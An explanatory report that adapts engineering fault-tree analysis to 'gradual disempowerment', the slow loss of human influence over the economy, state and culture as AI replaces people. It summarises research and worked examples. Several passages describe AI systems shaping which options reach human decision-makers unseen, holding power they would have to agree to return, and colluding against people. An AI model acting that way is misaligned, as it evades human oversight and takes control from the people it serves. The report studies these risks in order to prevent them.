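# Fault trees and the gradual loss of human influence

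## What are fault trees, and what is gradual disempowerment?

A fault tree is a diagram that traces one undesired event back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. The undesired event, called the top event, is placed at the top of the tree. It might be an accidental missile launch or the loss of cooling in a reactor. Engineers draw fault trees for missiles, reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, often before anything has gone wrong, to learn which failures matter most and where a safeguard would help most.

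Gradual disempowerment is a slow and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them. A January 2025 paper gave the idea its present form. The loss may happen without any single disaster. Fault trees were not designed for this kind of outcome, but anyone who wants to prevent it faces the same questions as a safety engineer: what would have to go wrong, and protecting which things would be enough to prevent it?

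### Origins of the method

Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree in 1962, under a US Air Force contract to study the launch controls of the Minuteman intercontinental ballistic missile. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, which deals with a later version of the missile, credits the concept to Bell's *Launch Control Safety Study* of 15 September 1962. The top event in the plan's sample tree is "inadvertent launch", which Boeing's engineers defined as at least the removal of the silo cover and the ignition of the first stage.

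Three branches lead to that event. In the first, a fault in the chain of command signals sets off the normal launch sequence from its beginning. In the second, random failures open the silo and light the engine without a launch sequence. In the third, the sequence starts partway through, and random failures have already had the same effect as the steps it skipped. An engineer who checked the parts one at a time could easily miss the third branch, because neither the partial sequence nor those random failures would launch the missile alone.

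Three fault trees were enough to give a complete overview of the Minuteman missile, according to NASA's guide to the technique, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). The trees covered a programmed launch that nobody intended, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. Boeing then adapted fault trees to aircraft, including its planned supersonic transport, according to its *Fault Tree for Safety*.

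NASA gave up quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation for the Apollo programme put the chance of a successful mission very low, and it returned to the subject only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already published the Reactor Safety Study in 1975, which used fault trees to estimate how likely a plant's safety systems were to fail. A group that reviewed the study urged the commission to use such methods more widely, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 led the industry to accept them. The standard text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), presents the material from a course that more than 200 of the commission's staff and contractors had taken. NASA's 2002 guide revises that book and adds material on human error, feedback and failures that share a cause.

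### How a tree works

Engineers call fault tree analysis deductive because it works backward from a failure to its causes. Stamatelatos and colleagues compare it to the work of Sherlock Holmes, who reconstructs the events leading up to a crime from the evidence. In an inductive analysis, an analyst supposes that a pipe has burst or a control surface has come off, and asks what happens next. The best-known inductive method, failure mode and effects analysis, uses a table to list the ways each component can fail and what each failure would do to the whole system.

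Deduction keeps attention on the event that matters, but it finds only the causes of events that someone thought to put at the top of the tree. Induction can find harms that nobody had listed, but a table of single failures leaves out combinations of failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend using both.

Each deductive step goes back only to the immediate causes, so that the analyst doesn't skip any causes in between. If a tap gives no water, the immediate causes are that something blocks the tap or that no water reaches it. If no water reaches it, the analyst asks the same question about the pipe behind the tap, then about the valve behind the pipe. An analyst who immediately blamed the water company for cutting off the supply would overlook the valve. The analysis stops at basic events, the causes at the bottom of the tree that the analyst does not break down further, usually because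 failure data exist at that level or because more detail would not change any decision.

Gates join causes to their effects. Under an OR gate, any one of the causes produces the effect, while an AND gate requires all of them. Boeing told its engineers to use OR if a cause would produce the effect by itself, and otherwise to work out everything the effect requires and use AND. Other gates fall in between, such as the 2-of-3 gate, where any two of three causes are enough.

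One of NASA's examples, with invented numbers added, shows how much the choice matters. A spacecraft gets its electricity from two fuel cells and a battery. Suppose that over one mission each fuel cell has a 1% chance of failing and the battery a 2% chance, and that no failure makes another more likely. The probability of the top event, a loss of adequate power, depends on how many of the three sources the equipment needs.

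| Sources needed | Gate over the failures | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets | Chance of losing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | AND | {cell 1, cell 2, battery} | {cell 1}, {cell 2}, {battery} | 0.000002 |
| Any two | 2-of-3 | {cell 1, cell 2}, {cell 1, battery}, {cell 2, battery} | the same three pairs | 0.000496 |
| All three | OR | {cell 1}, {cell 2}, {battery} | {cell 1, cell 2, battery} | 0.039502 |

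For the AND gate, the probability of failure is the product 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.000002. For the OR gate, all three sources work with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.960498, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.960498 = 0.039502. For the 2-of-3 gate, the three possible pairs of failures have probabilities of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.0002, which add up to 0.0005. That sum counts the probability of all three sources failing three times, so one subtracts it twice and gets 0.000496. With the same sources and failure rates, the spacecraft is nearly twenty thousand times more likely to be short of power under the OR gate than under the AND gate.

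The middle columns contain the two ideas that the rest of this report relies on most. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic events that together cause the top event; if any one is removed, the others are not enough. A minimal path set is a smallest set of basic events whose prevention guarantees that the top event does not happen. Under the AND gate, a single reliable battery is enough to prevent the top event, but under the OR gate all three sources must be protected.

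In real fault trees, gates feed into other gates. Suppose the equipment can run on any one source, but all the power travels through a single cable with a 1-in-10,000 chance of breaking. The top event is now the output of an OR gate, whose inputs are the cable breaking and the AND gate for the three sources. The minimal cut sets are {cable} and {cell 1, cell 2, battery}, and the chance of losing power rises from 2 in a million to about 102 in a million. The cable accounts for 98% of that, so a fourth power source would be a waste of money. Engineers draw fault trees to reach this kind of conclusion.

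The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. A cold spell that disabled both fuel cells and the battery would be enough by itself to cause the overall failure, just as a cable fault would. Engineers call this a common cause, and it can make three safeguards little better than one.

A fault tree can be used without probabilities. Stamatelatos and colleagues class it as a qualitative model that analysts often choose to quantify, and the cut sets and path sets follow from the gates alone. Any use of the method on a whole society would have to rely on this qualitative analysis, since nobody has failure rates for institutions such as parliaments.

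### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system, or group of people controlling one, seizes power. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve such a seizure. Kulveit and colleagues later presented the argument at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

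Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well, but that nothing in their nature guarantees this. People keep these systems answerable in two ways. The explicit way is through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking, boycotting, choosing what to buy and going to court. The implicit way is through institutions' dependence on human work, taxes and consent. Because of this dependence, even institutions run with little concern for people have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit way may matter more, and that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

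The economy is the clearest case. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has taken about 60% of output for over a century. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines did not change this. A calculator took over the arithmetic, but a person still decided which sums were worth doing. An AI system that can also make that decision competes for the whole job. If such systems do most work better and more cheaply, households no longer earn much from wages, and people's influence shrinks both as workers and as consumers. Strikes put little pressure on an employer who can run the plant without the strikers, and boycotts have little effect when the consumers have small incomes.

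States depend on people for revenue, for soldiers and officials, and for everyday compliance with the law. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence pushed governments towards more responsive institutions, because a state that needs skilled workers and willing recruits has reason to build schools and extend rights. They point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income rather than taxes, as a sign that governments listen less when they depend less on their people. AI could reduce that dependence much further by supplying the revenue, the administration and the police. Every government so far has had to consider that its soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft, interpret and carry out the laws.

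The argument about culture is based on ideas from the study of cultural evolution. Beliefs, customs and stories spread from person to person, and those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. This was a weak safeguard, as the history of murderous ideologies shows, but it limited how harmful a culture could become to its own people. Once AI systems write, select and even consume a large share of cultural content, an idea can thrive without benefiting the people who hold it, and can spread faster than people learn to resist it.

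People would go along with this mostly because each step benefits those who take it. A firm that insists on human review of every decision becomes less competitive than a firm that does not. Governments fear falling behind rival governments. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, so machines take them over sooner. This can happen without anyone wanting the final outcome or any AI system scheming to bring it about.

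The three channels of influence, economic, political and cultural, might protect one another. People who lose their wages, for example, still have votes, and can vote for a share of the profits. Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility and give an example of how it could fail. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. Household spending recovers, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue, so the repair to the economic channel has weakened the political one. The stronger party also determines how influence in one channel affects the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using money to win favourable laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people would have the same means and a similar motive. This is reinforcing feedback, in which an effect strengthens its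 own cause.

The result might not look like a disaster, at least for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer while their share of control shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure land, energy or food in competition with machines. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the first could lead to the second, and ultimately to extinction. Total economic output could grow rapidly throughout.

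There is reasonable evidence that states have listened to people partly because they needed them. There is no direct test of the further claim that people's influence would collapse once states stopped needing them. Oil states come closest, but they are an imperfect guide. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that votes and courts can survive a large drop in a state's dependence on its people. But Norway still relies on Norwegian workers, officials and soldiers, so it can't show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people. The argument is best read as describing a mechanism that could operate, since there is some historical precedent for its parts but none for the whole process.

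*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, objects that they assume, explicitly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI. They do rely on that assumption. If AI stalled well short of replacing most human work, much of the dependence on human work that protects people would remain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds an earlier stage, in which people will compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. If those teams win because they are more efficient, and the assistant's leanings rather than the person's shape what they produce, people could begin to lose influence while they still have jobs.

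This amounts to disempowerment in the full sense only if it is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as humanity losing both its meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic means of getting it back. Handing decisions to machines does not meet this definition if people can still take the decisions back or replace the system that makes them.

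### Slow damage that ends in a crash

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh described a slow route to catastrophe a year before Kulveit and colleagues did. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI build up and interact, weakening society's ability to absorb shocks until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

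Kasirzadeh illustrates the second with a thought experiment set in 2040. By then, fabricated media have degraded public debate, household devices have become entry points for criminals, surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem is serious, but none is fatal. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash and riots follow. Neither citizens nor neighbouring countries believe the governments that might once have coordinated a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

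In the decisive route, trouble comes from one superintelligence, spreads everywhere at once, and races in one direction. In the accumulative hypothesis, it comes from many sources, spreads through particular clusters of institutions, and builds up through interactions. Kulveit and colleagues cite this hypothesis as related work, and the two accounts are clearly similar, but they end differently. Kasirzadeh's institutions grow fragile and then break. In gradual disempowerment, institutions may work better than ever, with less crime and higher growth, while people gradually lose their hold on them. Kasirzadeh's collapse could easily go at the top of a fault tree because it has a trigger and a date. It is much less clear what to put there for a loss that has no clear trigger or date.

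### Why the match is in doubt

In a fault tree, the outcome either happens or does not. That suits a crash or an explosion. Stamatelatos and colleagues concede that even a valve that opens partway is difficult to model, because it can stop at any point between open and closed. Human influence over an economy also varies by degree, and it is far harder to measure than a valve's position. It could fall for decades without crossing any threshold that observers would agree on.

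The method also needs causes that an analyst can tell apart. Vesely and colleagues define a system as "a deterministic entity comprising an interacting collection of discrete elements", and say that an analyst must be able to identify both the whole and its parts. They note that the plumbing of a house can be analysed this way, but Dante's Inferno can't, even though Dante divided it into levels. Society lies somewhere between the two. Tax revenue, public opinion and the demand for labour are real, but each is partly made of the others. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a loss in one contributes to a loss in the next, which then makes the first loss larger, whereas the branches of a fault tree run only from causes up to effects.

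Time is another difficulty, because a fault tree is a snapshot of a system in one configuration. Vesely and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with four engines. When one engine fails, the aircraft becomes a different system with different landing characteristics. When two fail, there are six possible systems, depending on which two. With only four engines, the number of configurations is manageable. In gradual disempowerment, we need to explain the changes in configuration themselves, since every ministry or company that replaces its staff alters the system under study.

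These reasons for doubt don't settle the question. The engineers never limited their subject to hardware. Vesely and colleagues count a local school system as a system, and both handbooks allow for human error. Some writers on AI have already borrowed the engineers' terms without their methods. Sienicki and Sienicki call their study a failure-mode analysis, but they state that it is not the standard engineering procedure, and they assign no scores and estimate no probability of extinction.

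The pre-mortem is a looser, much less demanding alternative in which people assume that a plan has already failed and explain how. The result is a story, which can cover thirty years and include feedback loops without breaking the method's rules.

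## Can a gradual loss be stated as a top event?

An engineer has to state the top event before drawing any gates, because the rest of the tree follows from it. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that analysts get it wrong surprisingly often, because they assume they know what the decision maker wants without checking. A tree built on the wrong event can be logically correct and still lead to a bad decision.

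One mission may need several trees because each kind of loss has its own causes. A crewed launch can end in the loss of the vehicle, the crew or the mission, and an escape system that pulls the crew clear of a burning rocket prevents only the loss of the crew. For an uncrewed flight that brings samples back from Mars, one tree might start from a leaking sample container and another from a failure to return any samples.

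The handbook advises defining success first. If a cooling system succeeds when at least two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, it fails when fewer than two do so. The analyst must also specify the system's initial state, and both what the fault is and when it occurs.

A small change in the wording of the top event can reverse the logic of the whole tree. In one of the handbook's examples, water runs from a source through valve A and then valve B to a receiver. If the top event is "no flow", it occurs when the source is dry, A blocks the water, or B does, so the tree consists of OR gates. If the top event is "inadvertent flow", the source must send water when it should not, and both valves must let it through, so the tree consists of AND gates. If each fault independently has a 1% chance, the chance of no flow is about 3%, and the chance of inadvertent flow is one in a million.

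The same thing happens with political influence. Suppose a measure has to pass through an election, a parliament and a ministry before it takes effect. The event "A measure that most people want does not take effect" needs only one stage to block the measure, while "A measure that nobody approved takes effect" needs all three to let it through. Someone who fears that people will lose influence over the state could mean either. Blocked measures are common in any democracy, so a tree for the first event would reveal little about AI.

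### What "lost influence" leaves open

"Humans have lost influence" is too vague to be a top event. It leaves open which humans have lost influence, over what, how much, by when, and whether they could get it back.

Stamatelatos and colleagues show that failure comes in degrees with the example of a commuter who hopes to reach the office at 8:30 but can tolerate 9:00. Mishaps range from a lost hubcap to a traffic jam to a fatal crash. Fault trees generally deal with the worst end of such a scale, but much of the worry about human influence concerns the middle.

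Recent attempts to measure influence define it differently. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats a person's power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines it across people and over time. The paper does not examine people's ability to affect one another's power, which is a large part of politics. *Who's in Charge?* measures something narrower, "situational disempowerment", which includes how inaccurate a person's beliefs about reality are. The researchers chose it because they could study it in real conversations with AI assistants. They found that the potential for it had grown over time in user feedback data, but could not be sure why. Many misled individuals could weaken an electorate, but the measure does not show whether this has happened.

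The word "humans" is also unclear. If a president and the owners of two AI companies made every important decision, humans would still be in charge, although almost nobody would have any influence. A top event about humanity as a whole would miss this concentration of power. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a compound measure of how much power different groups have to shape AI.

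An engineer would also notice that the framework of Kulveit and colleagues lacks an initial state. The essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the framework depends on institutions serving people well enough today for corrective feedback to work. If they don't, the rest of the argument needs re-examining.

An analyst can repair the statement of the top event in four ways: put a threshold on an index of influence, define the top event as the loss of the ability to recover, use several top events, or allow for states between working and failed.

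### A threshold on an index

"Human influence is below 50 out of 100 on 1 January 2050" is a proper top event. The difficulty is in producing the number. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes an index for culture with four parts, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Production** is the share of people's attention that goes to works made mainly by humans.
- **Selection** is the share of decisions about what to distribute that humans make, weighted by each channel's audience. A decision counts only if a person can override the algorithm and overrides happen often enough.
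- **Participation** is the share of social time that people spend with other people rather than with AI.
- **Diversity** is the variety of AI-made culture relative to human culture, capped at 1.

The index is a weighted average of the four. Sahoo wants citizen assemblies to set the weights, because experts who set them alone could impose one culture's priorities on everybody else.

Suppose the scores are 0.4 for production, 0.3 for selection, 0.9 for participation and 1.0 for diversity. With equal weights, the index is 0.65. An assembly that cared mostly about who makes and selects culture might give those two parts weights of 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each, which would make the index 0.47. If the top event is a score below 0.5, it has happened under the second set of weights but not under the first, although the facts are the same. Averaging also lets a high score on one part make up for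 a low score on another, and a culture written entirely by AI could still get the full score for diversity.

Sahoo adds an alarm that requires regulators to investigate if any part falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months. The alarm can miss a slow decline. If the limit were five points, a part could fall by four points a year, from 90 to 10 over twenty years, without setting it off.

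Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, offer measures with a less arbitrary threshold than a score of 50 out of 100. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and count "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a decision by themselves. On a committee of five that votes by majority, the smallest decisive coalitions are the ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of those ten groups is all human, and people can outvote the AI systems only by agreeing unanimously. The threshold is the third seat, which lets AI systems settle decisions alone and leaves people unable to.

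Counting seats would not detect what Moon and Boudreaux call agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the human members. In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux called this practically invisible, because people never learn which options the AI excluded. Boudreaux suggests watching trends, such as how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI system's authority is.

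Even these trends are ambiguous. People may rarely override an AI system because it is usually right, or because they have stopped checking. A LessWrong post, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, argues that many proposed metrics do not separate empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. People who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost anything important. The post suggests sending human overseers some cases that they should reject and seeing whether they do. A commenter replied that this would miss failures caused by institutions, such as when officials spot a problem but fear the legal liability of acting on it.

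Published trackers have a similar limitation. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's influence over important social functions, but AI can gain influence without people losing an equal amount. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compares countries' laws, initiatives and other governance measures but does not assess whether they work, so a country could score well while its citizens lost influence.

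Any threshold also discards information. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) explains that most reliability analyses use a limit to sort states into two categories, and that the resulting measures ignore differences in consequences within each category. A society that scores 49 and one that scores 3 would both count as failed. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics, but leave open where the thresholds should be.

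### Losing the ability to recover

Kulveit and colleagues fear a loss that is "effectively irreversible". This suggests a top event with a clearer date, the point at which people can no longer regain their influence. Even a decline that takes decades may contain such a point.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to recover. AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. AI might also be built into so many institutions that removing it would be too costly and complex. Any one of these could be enough to prevent recovery, so a fault tree would join them with an OR gate.

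Researchers at MIT have modelled one way skills could disappear. People who study something for themselves also add to a common stock of knowledge. Accurate AI gives them less reason to study, so the stock shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can still benefit society overall, but the damage very accurate AI does to shared knowledge outweighs its benefit. The model has a tipping point at a critical level of knowledge. In a system like this, people could lose the chance to recover while plenty of knowledge remained and nothing looked wrong.

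This makes the event hard to observe. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on an uncalibrated scale from 0 to 1, and point out that neither a low score nor a high estimated probability of permanent loss proves that the loss is permanent. They add that a civilisation's failure to recover from collapse by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. By that standard, nobody could ever confirm that the top event had happened, since recovery might always come later.

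Engineers deal with a similar problem by testing equipment against a time limit. A social equivalent of the success criterion for the pumps would be that people, given two years' notice, can run the power grid, the ports and the payment system for a month without AI. Failing that test would be an event with a date. Moon and Boudreaux recommend something close to this, that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping the necessary expertise and institutions alive. However, a realistic drill would be expensive, and failing it would show only that two years was not enough. Passing it would show that people had the skills, but not that those in power would let people use them.

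People might also stop wanting their influence back, and they would still pass every drill if they were able to take back control. Sahoo argues that cultural loss is hidden from the people it affects, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which studies one person who takes advice from an AI system, handles this by holding the person's original goals fixed. Its index is the value the person could have attained alone minus the value they can expect after a period of taking advice, both judged by those original goals. The paper leaves changes in the goals to future work. Such changes would be hard to set aside over thirty years and across a whole society.

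### Several top events

NASA's engineers use separate trees for the loss of the vehicle, crew and mission. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts who are unsure of the top event to list several candidates. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly separate three outcomes. Extinction means that no members of *Homo sapiens* remain, so a disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. In irreversible collapse, people may survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment can happen to a large, healthy and prosperous population.

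Kulveit and colleagues treat relative disempowerment, absolute disempowerment and extinction more like stages of a single decline. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that the outcomes may overlap and need not occur in a particular order, and that evidence for one is not evidence for another. Their definition of existential catastrophe is equivalent to an OR gate over the three. They caution that multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome does not generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because the outcomes may not be independent.

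An analyst could also draw one tree for each channel of influence. Narrow events are easier to observe. For example, a statistical office could report that wages had fallen below 30% of national income. Researchers would find it harder to establish that elections no longer affected policy, but they could look for evidence. Separate trees also prevent a healthy culture from offsetting a ruined labour market, as it could in an average across channels.

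Separate trees work badly when a loss is spread across channels or moves between them. If every channel stayed just above its threshold, no top event would occur, even though people had lost a lot of influence overall. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, the state income for every citizen would look like an improvement in the economic tree and a danger in the political one.

### States between working and failed

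Engineers have models for equipment that partly works. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (2013) describes an electrical component that can work, fail open or fail short. An ordinary fault tree has to treat the two failures as separate yes-or-no events and add a non-standard gate to rule out both happening at once, while a multi-state model lists all three states. *Algorithms for Bayesian network modeling and reliability inference of complex multistate systems* (2022) grades a satellite's attitude control system from 4 (working normally) to 1 (failed). If one of its two subsystems works normally and the other has dropped one level, the system drops to 3. If either subsystem fails, the system fails. Any other degraded combination puts it at 2.

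Some fault trees can include gradual wear. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking of Smart Building Maintenance using Fault Maintenance Trees* (2018) uses trees in which a component degrades through several levels over time and is repaired if an inspection finds it below a threshold. Gradual disempowerment looks more like this kind of wear than like a valve that suddenly sticks.

The drawback is that somebody has to specify what every combination of states would do. *A fuzzy reliability assessment methodology for city gas stations* replaces AND and OR gates with tables of rules, based on failure records and expert experience. In one table, three components can each be sound, half failed or fully failed. If just one is half failed, the rule gives a 20% likelihood that the subsystem is sound, 40% that it is half failed and 40% that it has failed. If two are half failed, the likelihood of complete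 failure rises to 60%. Three components with three states each need 27 rules, and ten would need 59,049. Nobody has records comparable to the gas engineers' for what happens to a society when its labour market and its parliament are both half failed.

Using graded states may also amount to using several top events. *Towards the Formal Performance Analysis of Multistate Coherent Systems* (2021) describes a method by Caldarola that gives each state of a component its own yes-or-no variable, which reduces a multi-state system to a binary one. To find minimal cut sets, an analyst still has to choose a level, such as "influence at level 2 or below", and trace its causes.

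Most fuzzy fault trees deal with uncertainty about probabilities rather than vagueness about whether an event has happened. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a road trip that either fails or does not, where only the probabilities are fuzzy. The trip fails if both the phone and the car fail, and the car fails if its engine or battery fails. The engine and battery have failure probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, so the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46. The analyst is unsure about the phone, and gives full trust to a failure probability of 0.8 and a trust of 0.7 to a probability of 0.5. The trip's failure probability is then 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368 with full trust, or 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 with a trust of 0.7.

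*Fuzzy states as a basis for a theory of fuzzy reliability*, by Cai, Wen and Zhang, goes further and drops the assumption that a system must be either fully working or fully failed. *A profust reliability based approach to prognostics and health management* later applied this idea, describing a system's condition with any value from 0 to 1, which suits gradual physical wear. A society could then be 0.6 disempowered. This describes a borderline case more accurately, but nobody could observe the 0.6 directly. Somebody would have to decide how much disempowerment a given fall in wages or voting power amounts to, and people who disagreed about a threshold would probably disagree about that too.

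### One history, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice. Over twenty years, a country's firms replace most of their workers with AI. In year 8, the last courses in running the grid, the ports and the payment system without AI close. The experienced staff have already retired. Elections still change the government, and people still make most of the country's culture. In year 22, voters elect a government that promises to put people back in charge of essential services, but it tries for two years and fails. The scores for influence are out of 100.

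| Year | Economic | Political | Cultural | Average | Could people run essential services after two years' notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 | Yes |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Yes |
| 10 | 65 | 75 | 76 | 72 | No |
| 15 | 45 | 72 | 72 | 63 | No |
| 20 | 28 | 68 | 69 | 55 | No |
| 25 | 25 | 66 | 68 | 53 | No |
| 30 | 24 | 65 | 67 | 52 | No |

If the top event is an average below 50, it never happens unless the weight on the economy is doubled, in which case the average falls to about 48 by year 20. If the top event is the loss of the ability to recover, it happens around year 8, when the average is still above 70, but nobody finds out until year 24 unless the government has been running drills. If each channel has its own top event, with a threshold of 40, the economic one happens between years 15 and 20 and the other two never do.

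The recovery test is the closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, and it gives the earliest date in this history. It needs drills that governments may not want to pay for, though a falling index would be a good reason to hold one. A usable top event might read: "By 2050, people in this country could not regain effective influence over the economy, the state and culture within ten years of deciding to." An analyst would still have to set criteria for "effective influence" in each channel and decide what "and" means in "the economy, the state and culture". If people must be able to regain influence over all three, permanently losing any one is enough to cause the top event, so the gate directly beneath it is an OR. The gate is an AND if the top event requires the permanent loss of all three.

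## What does the tree look like, and which conditions are necessary?

A fault tree for gradual disempowerment could start from this top event: "On 1 January 2050, no collective action open to people in this country could restore their influence over the economy, the state and culture." The tree described here is an illustration, small enough to work through by hand. It is based on the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, who did not draw a fault tree.

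### Drawing the tree

Stamatelatos and colleagues call the rule of naming only immediate causes "think small", and add that those causes must be necessary and sufficient, meaning that the event cannot happen without them and nothing else is needed to cause it. "AI does most jobs" is not an immediate cause of the top event, because people without jobs can still vote. An analyst who began with jobs could miss everything that would have to go wrong with voting.

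Any collective action has to work through the economy, the state or culture, so the immediate causes are the loss of each of these three channels. The analyst should define all three causes before breaking any of them down, a practice Stamatelatos and colleagues call the complete-the-gate rule. Otherwise, the economic branch would probably get most of the attention, since it is easier to measure wages and output than whether votes still matter.

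People lose a channel only when their deliberate acts no longer work and institutions no longer depend on them, so an AND gate joins two basic events beneath each channel.

| Channel | People have lost explicit control | Institutions no longer need people |
|---|---|---|
| Economic | E1: strikes, boycotts, purchases and shareholdings no longer change what firms do | E2: firms can produce and sell without human workers or customers |
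| Political | P1: votes, lawsuits and protests no longer change what the state does | P2: the state can fund, staff and defend itself without its citizens |
| Cultural | C1: teaching, criticism and campaigning no longer change which ideas spread | C2: ideas can spread and last without people to carry them |

The tree could go deeper. Engineers draw a diamond around an event they leave undeveloped for lack of information, and all six of these events would get a diamond. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than stop too soon, and they warn that extra depth adds uncertainty where no data exist.

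The two events in each row are not independent, since deliberate acts have less effect once institutions rely less on people. According to the handbook, if one failure changes the system in which the next one happens, the second input to the AND gate should read "B given the occurrence of A". P1 then becomes "votes, lawsuits and protests no longer change what the state does, given that the state no longer needs its citizens".

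If P2 always led to P1, the AND gate would be redundant, and the political channel would depend on P2 alone. Nobody knows whether P2 would always lead to P1, because no state has yet functioned without its people. Keeping both events in the tree leaves the question open.

### Choosing the top gate

The gate that joins the three channels to the top event is still missing. Which gate belongs there depends on whether we think people who have lost one channel can use the others to regain it, for example by voting for a share of AI companies' profits.

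To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst replaces each lost channel with the two basic events beneath it. An AND gate at the top requires all three channels to fail, which gives a single set of six events. With a 2-of-3 gate, losing any two channels is enough, so there are three sets of four events. With an OR gate, losing any one channel is enough, so there are three sets of two.

Suppose each channel has a 0.3 chance of being lost by 2050, an invented figure, and the losses are independent. With an AND gate, the chance of the top event is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. With a 2-of-3 gate, the chance of losing exactly two channels is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.189, and adding the chance of losing all three gives 0.216. With an OR gate, people avoid the top event only if they keep all three channels, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the chance of the top event is 0.657.

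| Top gate | What the analyst has to believe | Minimal cut sets | Minimal path sets | Chance of top event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Any one surviving channel is enough to win back the rest | {E1, E2, P1, P2, C1, C2} | six sets of one event | 0.027 |
| 2-of-3 | Two surviving channels can win back the third, but one cannot win back two | {E1, E2, P1, P2}, {E1, E2, C1, C2}, {P1, P2, C1, C2} | twelve sets of two events | 0.216 |
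| OR | People cannot win back any lost channel, even with the other two intact | {E1, E2}, {P1, P2}, {C1, C2} | eight sets of three events | 0.657 |

The top event is 24 times more likely under the OR gate than under the AND gate, although the basic events and the odds for each channel are the same. (If the channels always fell together, the top event's probability would be 0.3 under every gate.) The path sets also differ. Under the AND gate, preventing any one of the six events is enough, whereas under the OR gate, people have to prevent at least one event in every channel. A state that could never do without its citizens would therefore protect people's influence everywhere under the AND gate.

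History gives the AND gate some support. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), drawing on the writer Nassim Taleb, argues that humanity has been resilient because it has many parts that do not fail in the same way at the same time. The economist Tyler Cowen also finds "checks and balances forever" a more likely future than one in which AI systems around the world collude against people. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi quotes Cowen and replies that the scenario involves no collusion. Thezvi adds that checks and balances among humans do not keep monkeys alive, and that those among AI systems would not keep us alive either. This is a fair reply to Cowen, but it does not count against the AND gate, because the tree defines a surviving channel as one in which people still have some influence.

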